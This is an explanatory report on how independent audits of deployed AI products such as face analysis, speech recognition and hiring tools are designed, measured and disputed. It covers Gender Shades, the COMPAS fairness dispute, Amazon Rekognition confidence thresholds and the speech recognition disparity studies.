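# Independent academic audits of deployed AI systems: how they are conducted and whether they lead to fixes

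## What an independent audit is and what counts as a fix

An independent audit of an AI system is a test of a particular, named system by people whom its maker neither employs nor controls, with the aim of holding the maker to account. Academics, journalists and campaigning organisations run such audits on products already in use, such as face analysis software, speech recognition, hiring tools and language models, and publish what they find. The company that makes or sells the product is the vendor. The idea has an older model in social science. To study discrimination in housing, researchers sent pairs of testers who differed in one respect, ethnicity for example, to the same landlords and compared how the landlords treated them. In 2014 Christian Sandvig and colleagues proposed adapting the method to algorithms, as Kun (2025) recounts in *Can AI be Accountable?*

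Researchers define "audit" differently. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) requires an identified target, stated expectations to judge it against, and assessors separate from the engineers who built it. This definition excludes papers on fairness in the abstract but includes audits by a team inside the company. In the stricter sense, an independent audit is done by what the paper calls an external auditor, who has no contract with the vendor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ties the term to deep access to non-public information. Under that definition, a university team that tests a product through its public interface is doing a third-party assessment, which the paper describes as valuable but insufficient.

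### Who tests and who pays

Vendors have full access to their own products when they test them, and they decide what to report. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, read 39 fact sheets that vendors filled in for the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments that buy AI systems. The form asks for performance figures, but 21 of the 39 gave no results. None of the results in the others came from publicly available test data, so a buyer could not check or compare them.

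In a paid compliance audit, the vendor hires an outside firm to do the testing, often because a law requires an audit, as New York City's does for hiring tools. The contract can shape the result. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, set the scope and made readers sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the findings.

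Vendors don't fund government tests, but these tests can still miss problems. Raji and colleagues point out that the US standards agency NIST regularly tested face recognition products for years but didn't measure differences between demographic groups until outsiders had done so in the 2018 Gender Shades audit.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade independence on a scale of who controls the auditor. The lowest level is self-review, followed by review by a second team under the same management, then by a separate organisation that the audited company pays. At the highest level, someone other than the company appoints and pays the auditor, who has an enforceable right of access. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that the audited company pays for most third-party algorithm audits. University researchers do not fit neatly into any of these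 levels, because the company does not pay them but nobody guarantees them access.

The best evidence that auditors' independence matters comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial on 473 plants. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other experts re-measure a fifth of the visits. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just below the legal limit, compared with 19% of independent re-measurements. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' readings and 14% of re-measurements fell in that range. The plants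 under the new system also became cleaner. Their waste water averaged about 150 milligrams per litre on one standard measure of organic pollution, compared with about 300 in the comparison group.

The trial changed several things at once, so its results cannot separate the effect of who pays from the effect of the re-measurement. A regulator also backed the trial. In another arm of the same study, extra government inspections produced more citations but no significant rise in costly penalties or fall in pollution. Outside auditors of AI cannot impose penalties, which is one reason to doubt that an accurate finding will be enough to get a product fixed.

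An auditor who takes no money from the vendor can still be biased. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts of interest, but political and ideological conflicts are harder to spot and contain.

### How a weak audit misleads

A poor audit can be worse than none, because buyers, judges and the public may trust a product more once somebody has examined it. Critics call this audit washing. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) gives a concrete example. US crime laboratories use software to estimate how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect, and they must validate it before using it. The paper compares five of these validation reports with ASB 018, a published standard for such work, and finds that all five could pass on a permissive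 reading of the standard. Yet two of the laboratories had given the software the true number of people whose DNA was in each sample, which analysts in real cases have to guess. When another laboratory let its analysts guess, they guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Only one of the five reports claimed to meet the standard and three predate it, so the study shows more about what the standard's wording permits than about how laboratories respond to it.

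Selective measurement is a simpler way to get the same result. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) warns that a company might audit only the metrics on which it does well. Independence is at best a partial defence, since vendors can use an outsider's method in their own advertising. Raji and colleagues report that the face recognition company Clearview AI claimed perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a methodology it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while facing legal action over where its photographs came from.

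### The steps of an audit

An auditor starts by choosing a target and a harm to investigate. Narrow questions work better than broad ones. Raji and colleagues suggest asking whether an advertising platform breaks a given provision of the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. Birhane and colleagues add that a vendor is more likely to respond if the auditor names the product and says what should change.

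Outside auditors usually have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs to the system and see its outputs. They build the inputs themselves, which may be a test set (a fixed collection of items with known correct answers) or pairs that differ in one detail, such as the name on a CV. Some auditors instead use records of decisions the system has already made.

The auditor then measures the system's behavior, ideally against a standard set beforehand. A careful auditor tests whether the result holds by repeating the run, changing the score threshold for a positive decision, or checking whether one unusual batch of inputs explains the whole effect. The auditor also needs to record dates and version numbers, because vendors keep changing their products. Brundage and colleagues caution that a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit may mislead within days or weeks.

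Auditors can give the vendor a set time to respond before they publish (coordinated disclosure), or they can disclose straight to the public. The last step, which accounts of auditing tend to leave out, is to test the system again. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and catalogued 390 auditing tools for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024). They sorted the tools into seven stages, from the discovery of harms to advocacy. Kun observes that none of these stages corresponds to updating the AI itself.

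### Measures and chance

For systems that give right or wrong answers, auditors usually summarize the results with the error gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served groups. For example, if a program that estimates age from photographs is wrong on 30 of 200 pictures of people over 60 and on 6 of 200 pictures of people under 30, its error rates are 15% and 3%, and the error gap is 12 points.

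Hiring tools need another measure, since nobody knows the "correct" answer for each applicant. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool recommends, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If the tool recommends 30 of 100 women and 100 of 200 men, the selection rates are 30% and 50%, and the women's impact ratio is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US practice, an impact ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant counts as adverse impact and usually triggers scrutiny. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites the rule as an example of a fairness test that regulation spells out.

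The condition about significance guards against sampling error, since a different sample would have given a somewhat different result. A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large, and the common cut-off is one time in twenty. With 30 errors in 200 photographs, the true error rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 10% to 21%. With 3 errors in 20, the same observed rate of 15%, the plausible range is about 3% to 38%. Halving the range takes roughly four times as many inputs. In a small hiring sample, one person can change the conclusion. If the tool recommends 3 of 10 women and 10 of 20 men, the impact ratio is 0.6, and recommending one more woman would raise it to 0.8, which no longer counts as a warning sign. A larger sample doesn't help if it is unrepresentative, so testing a system on ten thousand studio portraits shows little about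 how it handles security footage.

### The COMPAS dispute

An audit's conclusion can depend on which measure it uses, even when there is plenty of data and the arithmetic is correct. The standard example is COMPAS, a program used in US criminal justice to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the program's false positive rates, meaning the share of people who did not reoffend but had been marked as high risk. The rate was higher for Black defendants, and ProPublica argued that the program was discriminatory. The developer, Northpointe, answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score stood for the same risk of reoffending in each group.

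Both claims can hold at once. An invented example shows how:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 40 | 20 |
| Scored high risk | 60, of whom 36 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
| Scored low risk | 40, of whom 4 reoffend | 80, of whom 8 reoffend |
| Reoffending among high scorers | 60% | 60% |
| Reoffending among low scorers | 10% | 10% |
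| False positive rate | 24 of 60, or 40% | 8 of 80, or 10% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as a similar person in group B. The cause is the difference in reoffending rates. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of its high scorers who reoffend, and *m* the share of its reoffenders whom the program scores as low risk. Then:

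false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If *v* is the same for both groups and *p* is not, no amount of engineering can make the groups match on both the false positive rate and *m*, unless every high scorer reoffends.

Vadlamani and colleagues show that an auditing tool can confirm either ProPublica's claim or Northpointe's, depending on which definition of fairness it checks. Choosing a definition means judging which mistakes matter most. A defendant who would never have reoffended has good reason to care about false positives, while a judge reading a score wants it to mean the same thing for everyone. If auditors do not defend their choice of measure, the vendor can respond by citing a different one.

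### What counts as a fix

A fix is a change to the product, its use or its availability that reduces the fault the auditor reported. Many responses to audits fall short of that. From weakest to strongest, a vendor can acknowledge the problem, promise to act, change the product, withdraw it (by ending sales or removing the faulty feature), or make a change that a repeat test confirms. Withdrawal ends the harm for the customers it covers, but a vendor may withdraw a product from some buyers and go on supplying others.

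Surveys of audit "impact" often count outcomes other than fixes. Birhane and colleagues, who collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, deliberately included outcomes such as press coverage, and still judged the impact of academic work "often unclear". This may be partly because many researchers were not seeking change. Among abstracts of studies that tested products, models or algorithms, 32.5% mentioned some form of "bias" and only 14% mentioned "accountability".

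Any claimed fix has to survive three questions.

1. Did the product change? Outsiders can rarely inspect the system, so they depend on release notes, version numbers, the vendor's word and shifts in the outputs.

2. Did the fault shrink? This calls for a repeat test on the original measure, with samples large enough to rule out chance. It also calls for a look behind the summary figure. In the age-estimation example, the error gap would fall from 12 points to 4 if errors on the over-60s dropped from 15% to 7%. It would fall just as far if errors on the under-30s rose from 3% to 11%, which helps nobody.

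3. Did the audit cause it? *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) credits Gender Shades with having "led to fairer AI systems", a claim that needs a yes to all three questions. The causal one is the hardest, because vendors retrain their products anyway and because audits seldom arrive alone. HireVue announced that it would stop using facial analysis after ORCAA's audit, but only once a privacy group had filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission, as Birhane and colleagues note. The Gujarat researchers could settle the matter with a randomly chosen comparison group. For AI products the nearest substitute is usually a set of similar vendors that nobody audited, tested over the same period.

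## Testing face analysis products on balanced test sets

A product's score on a test set depends heavily on who is in the set. If nine faces in ten belong to light-skinned people, a product can fail on most of the others and still score well overall. A balanced test set contains enough people from each group for the auditor to measure the product's accuracy on each group separately. Buolamwini and Gebru built one for *Gender Shades* (2018) to test software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, which vendors call gender classification.

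### The design of Gender Shades

In April and May 2017 the two researchers tested Microsoft's Face API, IBM's Watson Visual Recognition and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. All three are application programming interfaces (APIs), which software developers build into their own products. The developer sends a photograph and gets back a label. An auditor with the same black-box access can test the model directly instead of through an app whose own design might cause the errors. Any fault in the API also passes into the products built on it.

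The researchers chose Microsoft and IBM for their large market shares. They added Face++ because earlier studies had found that face recognition systems from Asia and from the West each did better on their home populations. None of the three vendors gave accuracy figures on existing gender classification tests in its documentation. Naming several vendors made it hard for any of them to argue that the task was impossible, since a rival might have done better on the same photographs. It also gave each company a competitive reason to respond, which keeping the vendors anonymous would not have done.

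The paper lists Gebru's affiliation as Microsoft Research, so the audit was not strictly independent of Microsoft, one of the three vendors. Microsoft's product performed best, but the audit tested all three vendors' products on the same photographs and applied the same counting rule, which left little room for favouritism.

Existing test sets were too unbalanced to compare error rates across skin types and genders. In IJB-A, a US government set of 500 public figures, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Those 22 women were too few to estimate an error rate precisely.

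The researchers therefore assembled the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries rank high for the share of women in parliament, and people in the African and Nordic countries tend to have skin tones near opposite ends of the range. The set is 44.6% female and 46.4% darker-skinned. Legislators are public figures whose governments post their photographs under permissive licences. In her written testimony to a US House committee, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini (2019) contrasts this with the common practice of collecting images of faces without consent.

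Three annotators, including the researchers, labelled each face by sex and by skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. A surgical dermatologist supplied the definitive skin types. The researchers preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. They merged types I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", partly to allow for labels that were off by one type. They based the sex labels on names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance.

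### The 2017 results

The error rates below are the percentage of each group's faces that a product labelled with the wrong sex.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Error gap (points) | 20.8 | 33.7 | 34.4 |

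The published gap for Face++ is 0.1 percentage points smaller than the gap calculated from the rounded rates. The paper calls its accuracy figure "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of "female" answers that are right. The paper's numbers are consistent only if the figure is the share of women whom the product labelled correctly.

Splitting the results by both sex and skin type reveals differences that a split by either alone would miss. Face++ was most accurate on darker-skinned men and misclassified 6% of lighter-skinned women, but it misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. IBM's error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin type bias in commercial artificial intelligence systems*, two of the products had error rates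 of 46.5% and 46.8% for women with the darkest skin type, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Sampling error can't explain gaps this large. The benchmark has about 270 darker-skinned women, so IBM's true error rate for similar portraits was probably between 29% and 41%, far above its rate for any other group. The overall error rate also depends on the mix of people in the test set. If IBM's product had the same error rate for each group on a set with IJB-A's mix, its overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12%.

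Poor photographs were a more serious rival explanation, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African legislators, whose portraits were comparable in resolution to the European ones and who had the widest spread of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else. IBM's product misclassified 33.1% of these women and Face++ 36.0%. That makes image quality an unlikely main cause, but it doesn't prove that skin colour itself causes the errors. The researchers suggest that darker skin may go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the vendors' training data, though no vendor said what data it had used.

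### IBM and the uncertain answers

IBM responded by reporting a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women. Quartz's *If you're a darker-skinned woman, the best facial recognition software* quotes the company's statement that new software had cut the rate to about 3.5% (3.46% exactly) on a set of images modelled on the researchers' own. When outside auditors ran IBM's updated product on the original benchmark in August 2018, they measured a rate of 16.97%.

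IBM had counted only answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence. Confidence here is a score that the product attaches to each answer, and the auditors had counted every answer whatever its score. Since the photographs also differed, nobody can say exactly how much of the gap comes from the counting rule. An invented example shows how much it could explain:

| | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
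|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 200 | 200 |
| Answers above 99% confidence | 112, of which 4 wrong | 196, of which 0 wrong |
| Other answers | 88, of which 30 wrong | 4, of which 1 wrong |
| Error rate, all answers | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Error rate, confident answers only | 3.6% | 0% |
| Photographs with a confident answer | 56% | 98% |

The product is unchanged, but the error gap falls from 16.5 points to 3.6 because the calculation now ignores 88 of the women and four of the men. IBM's real scores in 2017 showed a similar pattern. Buolamwini and Gebru found that they were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but as low as about 0.75 for darker-skinned women, so a strict cut-off would discard photographs of darker-skinned women far more often.

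IBM's rule of counting only results above a confidence threshold is reasonable for a customer who has a person review the remaining photographs, but misleading for an application that must return a result for every photograph. An error rate calculated this way means little unless the vendor also publishes how many cases the threshold removed from each group.

Auditors also drop cases. The August 2018 test excluded photographs in which a product failed to find a face. If a product misses 20 faces out of 200 and misclassifies 27 of the remaining 180, its reported error rate is 15%, but it has failed 47 of the 200 people, or 23.5%. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarises a rebuttal in which Buolamwini herself makes this criticism of the field. She founded her campaigning organisation, the Algorithmic Justice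 League, after face analysis software failed to detect her until she put on a white mask, a failure that an error rate based only on detected faces would not include.

### Amazon and the default setting

Amazon's dispute with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) concerned face recognition, which is a different task from face analysis. Face analysis describes a face, for instance by sex or age. Face recognition compares a face with stored faces to identify the person, and the customer sets the minimum confidence level for reporting a match.

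The ACLU's *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, to search 25,000 arrest photographs for every member of Congress. The test kept Amazon's default threshold of 80% and cost $12.33. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members to people who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of the 28 were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. Rekognition therefore wrongly matched roughly one in ten members of colour and one in 25 of the rest. Chance would rarely produce such a difference, although it is based on a small number of matches.

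Amazon objected to the test's 80% confidence threshold. According to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), a spokesperson said that 80% was acceptable for photographs of "hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that the company guided police to use at least 95%. The next day Matt Wood, a manager in Amazon's cloud division, recommended 99% and wrote that Amazon had rerun the test on a collection of faces 30 times larger with no misidentifications. The ACLU (2018) replied that Amazon had changed its figure from 80% to 95% to 99% in 48 hours. It also cited a 2017 blog post on searching arrest photographs, in which Amazon and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, set the threshold at 85%.

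Practice in Washington County was looser still. The sheriff's office told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilise a confidence threshold." Deputies received five possible matches for every search and could not see the confidence scores, the Daily Herald reported. Amazon also defended Rekognition by saying that police almost always use it to narrow the field for human review, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). But without the scores, deputies had little basis for judging how far to trust the matches.

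Amazon was right that a test at an 80% confidence threshold doesn't measure performance at 99%. The ACLU measured what customers get with the default settings, which is also a fair test. A stricter threshold makes the system miss more of the people it is meant to find, which Amazon's figure of zero false matches doesn't show. Auditors can avoid much of this argument by reporting false matches and missed matches at several thresholds, including the default and the one the vendor recommends.

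The argument resumed in January 2019, after the repeat of Gender Shades included Rekognition and found a high error rate for darker-skinned women. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Wood objected that the auditors had used an outdated version, had not stated a confidence threshold, and had tested face analysis when the public worry was about face recognition. Amazon had tested gender classification on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

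A sample that size should reveal a gap of a few points, but outsiders could not check the result because Amazon did not publish the images or a breakdown by skin type. Buolamwini answered that customers often keep using old versions and default settings, and that software can assign high confidence to wrong answers. Her testimony addresses the difference between analysis and recognition by citing a February 2019 government-backed study of 11 commercial recognition systems. Skin reflectance affected accuracy more than any other factor the study examined. This suggests the problem was not confined to gender classification, though it is not specific evidence about Rekognition.

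### Strengths and limits of the design

Both audits were simple to run, and the ACLU's cost $12.33. Because a test set is fixed, other people can repeat the measurement later or extend it to new vendors. Few other audit designs allow such a direct comparison between competing products.

The controlled design of Gender Shades narrowed its results. Gender Shades tested only whether products labelled faces male or female, so it could not measure how they treated transgender or non-binary people. It used official portraits of cooperative subjects in fairly even lighting. The researchers chose easy photographs on purpose and expected higher error rates on ordinary ones. The subjects came from six parliaments, so most of the world was left out. An audit of face tools on Indian faces, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found that between 14.3% and 42.2% of age estimates were off by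 more than ten years. The institute's summary warns against applying audit findings from one country to another.

Vendors can also train their products to do well on a particular test set. The researchers initially kept the benchmark's images from the companies, but their paper described the set well enough for IBM to build a similar one. A company could add thousands of portraits of parliamentarians to its training data and do well on the benchmark without doing equally well on teenagers in poor light. Auditors can guard against this by keeping a second set of photographs secret or by replacing the images between tests.

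Balancing a test set by skin tone is harder than a split into lighter and darker faces suggests. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used an automatic classifier to sort the faces in several widely used datasets on a ten-step scale of skin tone. Even in FACET and FairFace, both designed for fairness testing, the faces clustered around steps 3 to 5, and no dataset had a substantial share at steps 6 to 10. The classifier will have made some mistakes, but an auditor who uses a ready-made "fair" dataset may still have too few people with the darkest skin to measure the group on which products did worst in Gender Shades.

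Most importantly, an error rate on a test set does not measure harm, because the same wrong label could spoil a search through holiday photographs or help send police after the wrong person. The share of matches that are wrong also depends on how the software is used. Buolamwini's testimony notes that police in South Wales reported a false-positive rate of 91% for face identification, and software that looks accurate in a laboratory can produce a figure like that. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 passers-by, ten of whom are on a watchlist. If the system finds all ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, it raises about 110 alerts, and 100 of them, or 91%, are false. An auditor would need police records to find the rate of false alerts in actual use. Greater accuracy may not help if the objection is to the surveillance itself.

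### Models that read and make images

Newer audits have had to adapt the design to general-purpose vision language models, which reply in text to almost any written question about an image. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested such models by asking whether the person in a photograph had various good and bad personality traits and recording the probability that each model gave to "yes". For the three darkest skin tones on a ten-step scale, that probability was above the overall average for more than 80% of the negative traits. For two lighter tones, it was above average for more than 65% of the positive traits.

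No photograph can show whether someone is honest, so these questions have no correct answers and the study has no error rate. The study shows that the models' answers shift with skin tone when they arguably shouldn't depend on the face at all. Counting the traits above average gives the direction of the shift but not its size. The method also needs the probability behind each answer, which a product that returns only text does not reveal. One of the models, BLIP-2, is a research release rather than a commercial service, so the findings may not apply to the assistants most people use.

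*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) examines two commercial image generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Unlike the products in Gender Shades, these produce faces rather than analyze them, so a balanced set of input faces cannot test them. The researchers instead supply neutral prompts and measure the gender and skin tone of the people who appear. The auditor has to decide what mix of people a neutral prompt should produce, and would reach different conclusions about the same pictures by comparing them with an even split, a country's population or the actual workforce in an occupation.

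## Testing speech recognition across groups of speakers

Auditors of speech recognition count errors word by word because a transcript can have any number of wrong words, whereas a face analysis product's label for a photograph is either right or wrong. They submit recordings of people from different groups to a commercial service, compare its transcripts with ones that human listeners made, and calculate an error rate for each group.

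### Word error rate and text cleaning

The usual measure is the word error rate:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Here *S* is the number of words the service replaced with other words (substitutions), *D* the number it left out (deletions), *I* the number it added (insertions), and *N* the number of words in the human transcript. The rate can exceed 100% because a service can add any number of words.

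Suppose someone says the nine-word sentence "um so she um went to the old store". Product A writes "so she went to the whole store", leaving out two words and replacing one. Product B writes "um so she um want to the old star", replacing two. Before comparing the human and machine transcripts, most auditors put both in lowercase and remove punctuation and, usually, fillers such as "um". Without its fillers, the sentence has seven words.

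| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate, every word counted | 3/9, or 33% | 2/9, or 22% |
| Word error rate, fillers removed | 1/7, or 14% | 2/7, or 29% |

Removing the fillers puts product A ahead. Which way of counting is better depends on the user, since a speech therapist may need every "um" and someone dictating an email would rather have none.

Cleaning rules also have to cover numbers, since one service may write "25" where another writes "twenty-five". *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) points out that a leading public ranking of speech recognition systems relies on cleaning code released with OpenAI's Whisper model, which does only basic cleaning in languages other than English. Punctuation can matter as much. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested current dictation products and found that most error rates on quiet English recordings fell between 3.9% and 9.5%.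 When the test also scored capitals and punctuation, the rates ran from 8.8% to 22.8%.

### The 2020 audit of five vendors

Many later audits follow the procedure that Koenecke, Nam and colleagues used in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). Koenecke's team tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews that linguists had already recorded. The 73 Black speakers came from Princeville, North Carolina; Washington, DC; and Rochester, New York. The 42 white speakers came from Sacramento and Humboldt County in California. The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched 2,141 snippets of Black speakers with 2,141 of white speakers on age, gender and length, for a total of 19.8 hours of audio.

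The five services had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five made more errors for Black speakers. Microsoft's had the lowest error rates, at 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%. The average error rate was highest for Black men, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. These averages arguably understate the difference. If a transcript is useless once more than half its words are wrong, 23% of Black speakers' snippets produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of white speakers' snippets.

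These numbers are now history. The journal received the paper in October 2019, so they describe products that are at least seven years old.

The design's main weakness was that all the Black speakers lived in the East and all the white speakers in California, so regional accents might explain part of the gap. To check this, a linguist counted features of African American English, a variety with its own regular pronunciation and grammar, in 150 snippets. Speakers in Princeville used the most, at 0.19 features per word, and the median error rate there was 38%. In Washington, the figures were 0.088 and 31%. Speakers in Rochester used the fewest, at 0.047, and the median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. Error rates therefore seem related to how people spoke and not simply to where they lived, though the researchers warn that each place had few speakers.

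### Whether the fault lies in sound or grammar

Speech recognition systems of that period generally had two parts. An acoustic model, trained on recordings, matched sounds to possible words, and a language model, trained on text, estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Koenecke and colleagues had only black-box access and could not inspect either part, so they looked for indirect evidence.

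The researchers first looked for a fault in how the services handled vocabulary and grammar. They pieced together the services' vocabularies from the transcripts and found that these covered 98% to 99% of the words each group spoke. The vendors' language models were private, so the researchers used three public ones instead, including OpenAI's GPT-2. On average, all three predicted the Black speakers' snippets more easily, so word choice and grammar did not seem to explain the gap.

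They then collected 206 pairs of recordings in which a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age said the same short phrase, such as "and my mother was a". The recordings in each pair could therefore differ only in sound.

| Word error rate on identical phrases | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
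| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

The researchers concluded from this that the problem was mainly in the acoustic models, probably because the vendors had trained them on too few recordings of Black speakers.

The phrases show that differences in pronunciation and rhythm are enough to produce a large gap. Grammar may still contribute, because a phrase entered the test only if a white speaker had said it too, which excluded most of the grammar specific to African American English. The average gap was also smaller in absolute terms on the phrases, about 10 percentage points compared with 16 on the full snippets. The public language models were also worse at predicting sentences that omit "is" or "are", a common feature of African American English. GPT-2, for example, gave "he a pastor" a much lower probability than "he's a pastor".

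Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested that feature directly. They ran five publicly released models on 10,036 utterances from the archive that had supplied the Black speakers' interviews in 2020. Leaving out "is" or "are" raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than shortening a final consonant cluster, as in "tes'" for "test", did. The shortening mostly affected recognition of the word itself. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. The study covers only one feature of grammar and one of pronunciation, and the five models may differ from those vendors sell, but the results give good reason to doubt that more recordings alone would close the gap.

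A study from Washington State avoids the problem of geography because all its speakers came from one region. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested four services on speakers who were Black, white, ChicanX (Mexican American) or Yakama, a Native American people of the region. Scott and colleagues describe the systems as state of the art, but they ran them in 2022, four years before presenting the work at a conference in May 2026.

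| Word error rate, 2022 | Black | White | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

White speakers had the lowest error rate on three services and tied with Black speakers on IBM's. The errors tended to occur with particular vowels, such as those in "cot" and "caught", which only some speakers in the region pronounce differently.

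Each group had only four speakers, so one unusual voice could shift the group's average by several points. The speakers also read words aloud in a fixed sentence, "write ___ today", which suits a study of vowels but prevents grammar from varying. The recordings therefore cannot support the paper's conclusion that pronunciation matters more than grammar.

### Speakers with aphasia

Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it hard to produce or understand words. Many people who have it also struggle to type, so they may depend on speech recognition more than others do. In *Addressing Pitfalls in Auditing Practices of Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (2025), Mei, Choi and colleagues tested services from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev AI. They used 6,185 recordings of 321 speakers with aphasia and a control group of 216 without it.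 The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research archive of people retelling stories and describing pictures. The final version, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, came out in June 2026, but all the main transcripts date from October 2023.

Every service had a higher error rate for speakers with aphasia than for speakers without it, by 6 to 10 percentage points. Rev AI had the lowest rates, 12% with aphasia and 6% without, and Microsoft had the highest, 17% and 9%.

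The size of the gap depends on who is in the comparison. The researchers repeated the analysis on 2,448 recordings matched on age, gender, race, education, background noise and number of words. They describe the result as consistent with the first, and the gap was still statistically significant for every service, but their appendix shows that it shrank to between 1 and 5 points. Matching on the number of words tends to exclude the people who can say least, and only 10 of the 97 recordings of global aphasia, the most severe type, remained. The smaller gap therefore reflects milder cases, while the larger one mixes the effect of aphasia with differences in age, education and recording length.

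Mei and colleagues argue that audits like this one commonly fall into three traps, and illustrate each with their own data. One trap is cleaning the text in only one way. One speaker began a sentence with "H- h- he he wanted to, they were um" and needed two attempts to finish it. The researchers removed fillers, word fragments, repeated words and repeated phrases, in that order, which left "He wanted to, they were having a ball." The table gives the resulting error rates for speakers with aphasia, averaged over recordings.

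| | Uncleaned | Fillers removed | All four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 32% | 23% | 21% |
| OpenAI Whisper | 57% | 26% | 23% |
| Amazon | 58% | 25% | 24% |
| AssemblyAI | 61% | 30% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 28% | 26% |
| Rev AI | 78% | 20% | 19% |

Rev AI goes from last place to first in one step. Fillers probably don't account for all of that improvement, because its raw transcripts also contained speaker labels and time stamps, and its error rate for the control group fell just as steeply, from 42% to 10%. The later steps change less, but still move AssemblyAI from last place to level with Amazon. The results also depend on the choice of statistical test. The 2026 version reports that Whisper does significantly better than Amazon with little cleaning and significantly worse with extensive cleaning, yet on the averages above Whisper stays a point ahead.

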